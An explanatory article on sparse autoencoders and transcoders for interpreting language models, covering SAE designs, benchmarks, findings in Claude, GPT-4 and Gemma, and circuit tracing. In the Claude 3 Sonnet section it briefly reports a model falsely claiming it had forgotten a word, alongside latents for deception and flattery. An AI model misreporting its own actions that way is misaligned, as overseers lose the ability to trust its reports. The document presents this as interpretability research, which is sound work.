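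If the vector is d₁ + d₂, the first latent gets 1 from its own feature and −0.5 from the other, and so does the second. The code is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, directions can overlap much less, so the errors are smaller if few features are active.

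The penalty causes a different error. For the vector 2d₁, if only the first latent is active, at f, the loss is

(2 − f)² + λf

The loss is lowest when f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best activation is 1.8, which gives a loss of 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.8 for the correct value of 2. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Here it lowers every activation by 0.2, so a feature with a strength below 0.2 gets an activation of zero.

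An SAE can use different directions for encoding and decoding. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used the same directions for both in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that represents it. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, and found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that tilted away from each other, which reduces false signals between related latents. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

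### Why sparsity might find meaningful directions

When there are more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written in many ways. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so (3, 1, 1) rebuilds 2d₁ just as well as (2, 0, 0). The penalty favors (2, 0, 0), whose entries sum to 2, over (3, 1, 1), whose entries sum to 5.

The sparsity penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Suppose its dictionary instead contained the two neuron axes and their opposites. The vector 2d₂ has coordinates (−1, 1.73), approximately, so the SAE would need two latents with a total activation of about 2.73 to reconstruct it. With d₂ in the dictionary, it needs only one latent, with an activation of 2. If the model's activations are sums of a few features, the penalty is lowest when the dictionary contains those features' directions, at least in simple cases like this one.

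The argument depends on the assumption that the model's features are sparse and represented as directions. The loss doesn't depend on what the model does with its activations, so a latent could correspond to a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by looking at each latent's effect on the model's output, which can serve as separate evidence about what the latent means because it isn't used in training.

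### From the visual cortex to language models

The idea comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), wanted to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented patterns at particular places. They described patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of natural scenes, as weighted sums of 192 patterns. The algorithm learned the patterns by minimising the squared error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many of them. One penalty they tried was the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is the L1 penalty.

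Most of the learned patterns resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. An older method, principal component analysis, had not produced such patterns. Olshausen and Field also applied their algorithm to artificial images made from known components, and it recovered those components. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case where there are more patterns than input dimensions, as in an SAE.

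Their algorithm searched for the best weights for every image, whereas an SAE's encoder computes its code in one step. A search would find the correct code for d₁ + d₂ in the earlier example, apart from shrinkage. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but chose the SAE, partly because it could handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a powerful search might recover features that the model couldn't access. An SAE is less likely to raise this concern because it is built much like one of the model's MLP layers.

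Cunningham and colleagues mention that Yun and colleagues had used sparse dictionary learning on a language model in 2021. In 2022, soon after *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, working at the AI company Conjecture, tried a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty and described the results in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions, then checked whether the SAE's directions matched the true feature directions.

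The sparse autoencoder recovered the true features of the artificial data almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers. It did so with sparsity penalties that varied by almost a factor of ten, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features. The results on a small language model looked quite different, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found its features.

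Two groups reported clearer results in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, while Bricken and colleagues worked on the MLP layer of their one-layer transformer. Both found many latents that were easier to interpret than neurons.

### Dead latents

Some latents die during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. Because ReLU then outputs zero for every input, small changes to a dead latent's encoder weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent can't revive it. Dead latents waste capacity, which matters because dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters.

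To solve this, they reset the dead latents four times during training. They pointed each dead latent at a vector chosen with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on it, which favored vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly. They also made the latent's encoder weights small so that it would start with little influence. The resets produced more latents that seemed interpretable and lowered the total loss, though the loss jumped temporarily after each one.

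Other latents are nearly dead. In some of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, a large group of latents were each active on only about one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable. Nanda found a similar group that contained more than half of his SAE's latents, nearly all with the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the latents in this group were active. Counting only completely dead latents therefore underestimates how much of a dictionary is wasted.

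### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

An encoder has to decide which latents are active and how strongly. The L1 penalty helps with the first task but causes shrinkage in the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two:

f = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is a gate, which is 1 if a latent should be active and 0 otherwise. The second factor estimates the latent's strength, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pushes the strength down. In practice, it applies to the positive part of the number inside the brackets, because a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient for training. An extra loss term penalizes poor reconstructions made from these same positive parts.

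The researchers made the rows of W_gate and W_mag point in the same directions, which reduces the number of parameters. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparable reconstructions. Each training step of a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so the researchers compared gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more latents.

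With this sharing of weights, the gate amounts to a threshold. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used a threshold directly, in a function called JumpReLU that sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Suppose a latent's input is 2 when its feature is present, and interference makes it 0.3 when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the false 0.3 through. A bias of −0.3 would remove it but lower the true value to 1.7, the same trade-off as in the pentagon of the toy models. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 2 and 0.

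The penalty for a JumpReLU SAE is λ times the number of active latents. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 for an activation of 2 and also for one of 1.8, so shrinking the activation from 2 to 1.8 doesn't lower it. The threshold is hard to learn because a tiny change in it has no effect on most inputs. The change does have a small effect on the average over many inputs, because a few of them lie close to the threshold. Training uses these few inputs to estimate whether dropping a latent would reduce the penalty by more than it would increase the error.

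Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 131,000 latents. At the same level of sparsity, JumpReLU consistently gave more accurate reconstructions than the gated design. But a few JumpReLU latents (fewer than 0.06%) were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Randomly chosen latents from the two designs did about equally well in the interpretability studies.

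### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka

A TopK SAE avoids the penalty by keeping only the k largest latent inputs and setting the others to zero. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it for language models in 2024. It causes no shrinkage, and researchers can choose the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. An additional loss term reduces the number of dead latents by training them to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison, JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's and often slightly better.

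TopK gives every token the same number of latents, even though some tokens may involve more features than others. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced later in 2024, sets only the average number per token. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two tokens. The latents' largest values are 5, 4 and 3 on the first token, and 1, 0.2 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 1 and 0.2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so that a token's code doesn't depend on which other tokens are processed with it.

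Another problem with a large dictionary is that a general feature may split into many specific ones. Bussmann, Nanda and two colleagues described Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, in 2025. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations by themselves, a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training therefore favors early latents that keep representing general features, even when later latents cover the details.

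All of these designs try to make x̂ close to x, but the size of an error may not reflect its importance. A large error does no harm if it lies in a direction that later layers ignore, while a small error in another direction could change the model's answer. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed end-to-end training, which puts the reconstruction back into the model and trains the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. The reconstruction could still lead to the same prediction by a different route through the later layers, so they also tried a version that penalised changes in those layers' activations.

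### How researchers measure quality

Two standard measures of an SAE are its squared reconstruction error and its L0, the average number of active latents. The error is often converted into explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Lowering L0 tends to raise the error, so researchers usually train several SAEs of each design and compare their errors at the same L0.

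The third measure is how well the model performs when the reconstruction replaces the original activations:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 5.0 with the activations set to zero, the SAE recovers 1 − 0.2/2.0 = 90% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues warned that such percentages make an SAE look better than it is, because a model with one layer zeroed out is an especially bad baseline. They could reach similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

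None of these measures shows whether the latents correspond to features. SAEBench, a collection of eight tests published in 2025, was meant to test this. In one test, called sparse probing, researchers train a simple classifier to identify a property of the text, such as its language, from only a few latents. Another uses a classifier that has learned a false association, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men. The test measures how much of this bias disappears when researchers ablate the latents most closely related to gender. In a third, researchers ablate the latents that matter most for one category and check whether the classifiers for other categories still work.

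*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these tests, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The two ablation tests did badly. With 500 latents removed, their scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. The newer probing test was the most reliable, with scores varying by only about 0.2% between repeated runs on the same SAE.

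Even so, the benchmarks often couldn't distinguish between similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of the 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, the best variant was different for each starting point. Small improvements on these scores from a single training run may therefore be noise.

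Averaging over latents causes a further problem, because some contribute far more to the reconstruction than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total latent activation on an input. The dictionaries contained between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, but the ten most frequently active accounted for 7.8% of the total in a typical SAE and more than 30% in some. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another, so a score that weights all latents equally can make an SAE seem more interpretable than it is in use.

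### How many latents should be active?

An SAE with the wrong L0 may learn the wrong directions, so researchers can't choose its sparsity freely. Comparing SAEs by their error at each L0 can miss this problem. Suppose a model has two features, a and b, at right angles, and b is present only when a is. The activations are then either a or a + b. An SAE limited to one latent per input can reconstruct both perfectly with one latent for a and another for a + b. Its code is as sparse as possible and its error is zero, but it has no latent for b.

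Allowing too many latents causes a different problem. If the SAE can use two at a time without a penalty, a and b would work, but so would any other pair of directions on either side of the two activation vectors, and the loss would not favour the correct pair.

In the 2025 paper *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso reported that SAEs mixed features together when L0 was too low or too high. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs had too few active latents. The Conjecture researchers had already found that an SAE with too small a penalty could have a low error and still recover few of the true features.

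Researchers can check this properly only when they know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a standard set of artificial activations for this purpose, with 16,384 known features. Many of the features are arranged in trees, where a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, like b and a in the example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents. They also found that L0 controlled a trade-off between latents activating when their feature is absent and failing to activate when it is present.

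*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for four designs on this benchmark. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned direction, so a perfect score would be 1.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active latents | Recovery, 20 active latents | Explained variance, 100 active latents | Recovery, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
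| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain about the same share of the variance, but TopK's directions are much closer to the true ones. The newer designs did worse than TopK in both columns. This ranking may not hold in general, because the training settings came from a different experiment and might not have suited every design. The artificial data is also easier than a language model in one respect, because its features are directions by construction. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, and a design that fails on it is unlikely to do better on a real model.

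## What did sparse autoencoders find in large models?

Researchers find out what an SAE has learned by checking whether each of its latents has a consistent meaning. Bricken and colleagues did this for their one-layer transformer, mostly using a dictionary of 4,096 latents for its 512 MLP neurons.

### Arabic script and DNA

They started with latents whose apparent meaning a simple program could check. One latent seemed to respond to Arabic script, so they scored each token s by how much more common it is in Arabic script than in text overall:

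score(s) = ln(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

A token that is 100 times as common in Arabic script has a score of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and one that is less common there has a negative score.

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% among the latent's weakest activations to 98% among activations above 5. The latent missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", but a second latent was active in exactly those places.

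To check that the model used this information, Bricken and colleagues ablated the latent, which lowered the probability the model gave to Arabic tokens in Arabic text. When they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. No single neuron matched the latent. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

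Another latent responded to DNA sequences. The program used to check it looked for strings made only of the letters A, C, G and T. When the program and the latent disagreed, the latent was usually right. For example, the program misclassified "TGG AGT" because of the space, but the latent did not. The latent was also active on "5'-", which often comes just before a sequence. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

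A latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had a lower correlation of 0.38 with the program used to check it. The mismatch probably came from the program, which also counted hexadecimal strings, even though these had their own latent.

### Rating latents against neurons

Bricken and colleagues had picked these latents because they were easy to check. For a fairer comparison, Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, from just above zero to the maximum, whereas the SoLU study described earlier had used only each neuron's strongest activations. He gave points for a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the examples and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely.

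The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't suggest what a neuron represented, while he and his colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it comes from one rater, who was also an author, and from only 162 latents and neurons. The comparison also left out the 11% of latents that were dead or almost never active.

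### Labels written by a language model

People can't label millions of latents by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automatic method, which they first used on neurons:

1. Show a language model some passages, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give a language model only the explanation and ask it to predict the activations on new passages.
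3. Score the explanation by how well the predictions match the true activations.

Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude for the first two steps. Its predictions were considerably better for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same explanations to predict which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The second test is useful additional evidence because the explanations were based only on where the latents were active.

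A convincing label can still be wrong, because top examples from different datasets can suggest different meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) for individual neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

Labels can also be too broad, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. One of the features that Bills and colleagues studied was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" received a high score. Suppose a text contains "stop" 50 times, and the feature is active on five of these. The label has 100% recall because it covers all five activations, but only 10% precision because the feature is inactive the other 45 times. Bills and colleagues scored labels on a mixture of top examples and random passages. Random passages rarely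 contain "stop", so the test seldom exposed the mistake. Latents in larger dictionaries tend to be more specific, which makes the problem worse.

Measuring precision properly takes a lot of compute, because a language model has to make predictions for a lot of text. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried labels made of exact token patterns, with some positions left open, which a program can check with little compute. The results varied widely. One latent's pattern had 97% precision and 56% recall, while another's had 6% and 5%. Such patterns can't express abstract meanings, so a low score doesn't prove that a latent lacks one.

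A third objection is that weak activations often don't fit the label, as with the Arabic latent. Top examples don't show this, so Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations for both the human and the automatic ratings, and found that weaker activations were less consistent with the labels. They argued that strong activations matter more because, in a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. They acknowledged that this argument is weaker for deeper models, where later layers can transform the signal.

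### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. But 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, which left about 12 million.

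One of these latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test such labels, Templeton and colleagues had a larger Claude model judge how well about 1,000 examples for each of four latents matched the latent's label. The examples with the strongest activations matched very well, and those with weaker activations matched less well. The bridge latent, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. This might mean that the strength of an activation in the model represents how closely something matches a concept, or that the SAE had not separated neighbouring features cleanly.

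A latent should also be active whenever its subject comes up, which is harder to measure. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In each language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

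Some latents seemed to represent more abstract properties. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It was also active on division by zero and other programming errors. When Templeton and colleagues turned this latent up on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault.

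For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in the earlier layers had activations that correlated above 0.3 with the latent's. So the SAE wasn't just recovering individual neurons, but a latent that differs from every neuron isn't necessarily a feature of the model.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. With 12 million live latents, a concept that appeared roughly once in 12 million tokens had about an even chance of having one. By this estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Several latents together may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for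 large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

Larger dictionaries also divided the same subject more finely. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one two, and the largest eleven. This makes it unclear which of these latents, if any, correspond to units the model uses.

### Steering and the Golden Gate Bridge

When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to a steered version for 24 hours in May 2024. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if someone asked how to spend $10, this version would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The programmer Simon Willison reports in his own *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) that when he asked for names for a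 pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The steering results are good evidence that the latent's direction can make the model talk about the bridge. They were also a separate test of the latent's label, which the researchers had chosen from the text that activated the latent. But Grindrod (2026) points out in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that noticeable effects usually require activations far above the normal range, and that steering often breaks the model. The demonstration therefore shows little about what the latent does at ordinary strengths.

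Ablation can test whether a latent affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", ablated each active latent in turn, and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

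A search for the most active latents would have missed most of these. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as expected. Templeton and colleagues admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the important latents mainly reflected the words of the prompt or the answer itself.

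They also found latents for subjects relevant to safety, such as insecure code, flattery, deception and biological weapons. Turning up the one for insecure code made the model write a program with a memory error that attackers can exploit. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed that it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before this answer. Turning it up made the model repeat the word and explain that it couldn't forget.

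Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these latents. Human writing includes many stories about betrayal, so it would be surprising if a model trained on it had no representation of deception. They thought it more important to find out when such latents are active.

### GPT-4 and Gemma

A month after Anthropic's results, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an SAE for GPT-4. They trained the SAE's 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the latents were dead. The main reasons were the additional loss term described earlier and starting each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction. In experiments without these measures, up to 90% of latents died.

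"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" found that larger dictionaries generally did better in its tests. One test checked whether any single latent could predict each of 61 properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment. But across random activations, rather than just the strongest ones, many latents still responded to a mixture of things, especially in GPT-4.

Replacing GPT-4's original activations with the SAE's reconstruction also raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the share of loss recovered, a measure that Bricken and colleagues had warned makes SAEs look better than they are.

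Outside researchers could not inspect the activations of Claude or GPT-4, but they could study Google's Gemma models, whose weights are public. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* announced a free collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. The collection had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. The SAEs covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions, so researchers could track how latents change from one layer to the next.

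Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended this to every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, and to the versions trained for conversation. The SAEs use the Matryoshka method to correct some flaws in the first collection. The release also includes transcoders, which approximate what an MLP layer computes. The SAEs and transcoders together have more than a trillion parameters, many times more than the Gemma 3 models themselves.

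Open dictionaries also let other researchers check the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with the models' MLP layers. It treated each neuron as a memory whose input weights detect a pattern and whose output weights add information to the residual stream. It found only a small difference in interpretability, whereas Jermyn's median scores had been 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The studies used different models and measures, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

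### The missing curve detectors

The gaps in InceptionV1's family of curve detectors, described earlier, allow a different kind of test. If the network represents curves in all orientations, some detectors might be spread over several neurons, and a study of single neurons would miss them.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into latents with clearer meanings. The new curve detectors are stronger evidence than a plausible theme in a latent's top examples, because the missing ones could be predicted from the known ones. But few other features belong to a family regular enough to allow such a prediction.

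### Summarising a conversation

Anthropic's researchers use SAEs to study safety-related behaviour in newer models, including signs of distress or of awareness that a conversation is a test. The large number of active latents has become a practical problem in this work. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers compared contrasting prompts to narrow down the relevant latents but still found the process unwieldy.

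In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson describe a possible solution, the turn-averaged SAE. They average the residual stream over the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train the SAE to reconstruct that average. A 500-token reply then has about 100 active latents in total. They tested this on Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model answered 95 instead of 88. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent in the turn-averaged SAE represented incorrect answers to number puzzles.

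Der and colleagues then used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare the two kinds of SAE. It chose the turn-averaged latents as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when picking the right turn from ten using only the latents, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one, whose latents often identify specific words. These results are preliminary and depend on one language model's judgement of whether the labels fit.

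## How are features traced into circuits in a language model?

An SAE trained on one layer can show that a latent for Texas is active on a prompt, but not what activated it or what the model does with it. Training another SAE on a later layer doesn't solve the problem, because the model's MLP neurons lie between the two sets of latents, and how a neuron responds to one latent depends on the neuron's other inputs.

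Suppose two latents with activations a and b feed a neuron that outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), and the neuron feeds a later latent. If b is 0, raising a from 0 to 1 changes nothing. If b is 1, the same change raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. The strength of the connection from the first latent to the later one therefore depends on b. In a real model, a latent's direction usually involves so many neurons that nobody can work through all the cases.

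*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the limits of an experiment on one sentence. The experiment might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent, but not whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the Polish latent is sometimes active without activating the later one.

### Sparse feature circuits

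Researchers can accept this limit and measure effects only on particular inputs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this with Pythia-70M in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer. They kept whatever an SAE did not reconstruct (1–15% of the variance) as an error term, so that latents and errors added up to the original activations.

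They then estimated what would happen if they patched each latent. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", let m be the model's preference for "are" over "is". Patching the latents one at a time would take too long, but gradients give an estimate for many of them at once:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

If raising a latent's activation by 1 would raise m by 0.5, and its activation is 3 on the first input and 1 on the second, the estimated effect is 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that samples the gradient at ten points between the two activations. A similar calculation estimates the effect of one latent on another. The circuit consists of the latents, errors and connections whose effects exceed a threshold.

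On tests of subject-verb agreement, circuits built from latents reproduced most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to reproduce half of it. This comparison favors the latents, because an error term counts as one node but can carry a lot of information. Without the error terms for the residual stream, the circuits did much worse. A circuit small enough to label by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and reproduced only 21% of the performance.

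Marks and colleagues also used their method to remove an unwanted gender cue from a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found 67 latents that contributed to its answers, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Many of these concerned gender. They ablated all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from each profession.

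| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Answers that ignore gender match gender 50% of the time, so the ablation removed nearly all of the cue without any balanced training data. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, and ablating 55 neurons chosen with the help of the balanced data raised accuracy on professions only to 75.5%. The result is good evidence for the labels on the latents but provides little evidence about the connections between them, since the researchers used only the list of latents.

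### Transcoders

Transcoders deal with the intervening neurons by replacing them. A transcoder has a wide, sparse hidden layer like an SAE's, but it takes the input to an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ is the activation of latent i. If dᵢ is that latent's decoder direction and eⱼ is the encoder direction of a later latent j, the direct contribution of i to j at the same position is

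zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ varies with the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5. This gives researchers something like the fixed weights between neurons that made circuits readable in InceptionV1. For connections that pass through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied by the head's output-value matrix and its attention weight, but did not try to explain the attention weight itself.

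They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as accurate as SAEs at the same sparsity. In a blind rating of 50 random latents of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable.

In a more demanding test, they tried to work out what randomly chosen latents in GPT-2 small meant from their connections alone. They did not read any text that activated the latents before guessing, so examples could not suggest the explanation. One latent received input from latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations, then confirmed this by reading text that activated it.

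### Cross-layer transcoders

A model often reinforces the same information in layer after layer, so using a separate transcoder for each layer can produce long, repetitive chains of latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in and found a path of length seven made entirely of latents for Copenhagen.

In October 2024 Anthropic had described crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for several layers, so that a feature that persists across layers can have one latent. A cross-layer transcoder applies this idea to the computations of MLP layers. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

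ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here a^k is the list of latent activations at layer k, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer ℓ. In the Copenhagen example, the chain collapsed into latents in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides the chain even if the original model uses one.

### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To study a model, they first replace all of its MLP layers with the transcoder. With this replacement, the research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy ones that the original got right with at least 80% confidence.

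A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record where each attention head attends and the rescaling factors in layer normalisation, and hold both fixed in the replacement. They then add an error node at each layer and position to supply whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP layer outputs (5, 2) and the transcoder reconstructs (4, 2.5), the error node supplies (1, −0.5). These corrections guarantee that the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

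The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens, and an edge for each direct effect of one node on another. With attention fixed, the latents' thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. Each direct effect is therefore the first node's activation times a weight, and the effects on a latent add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute values of the edges and scales those entering each node to add up to 1. In this scaled matrix A, the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If Texas latents supply 60% of the input to a latent that promotes "Austin", and Dallas latents supply 50% of the input to the Texas latents, the path from Dallas through Texas accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the influence on that latent. Adding up paths of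 every length gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

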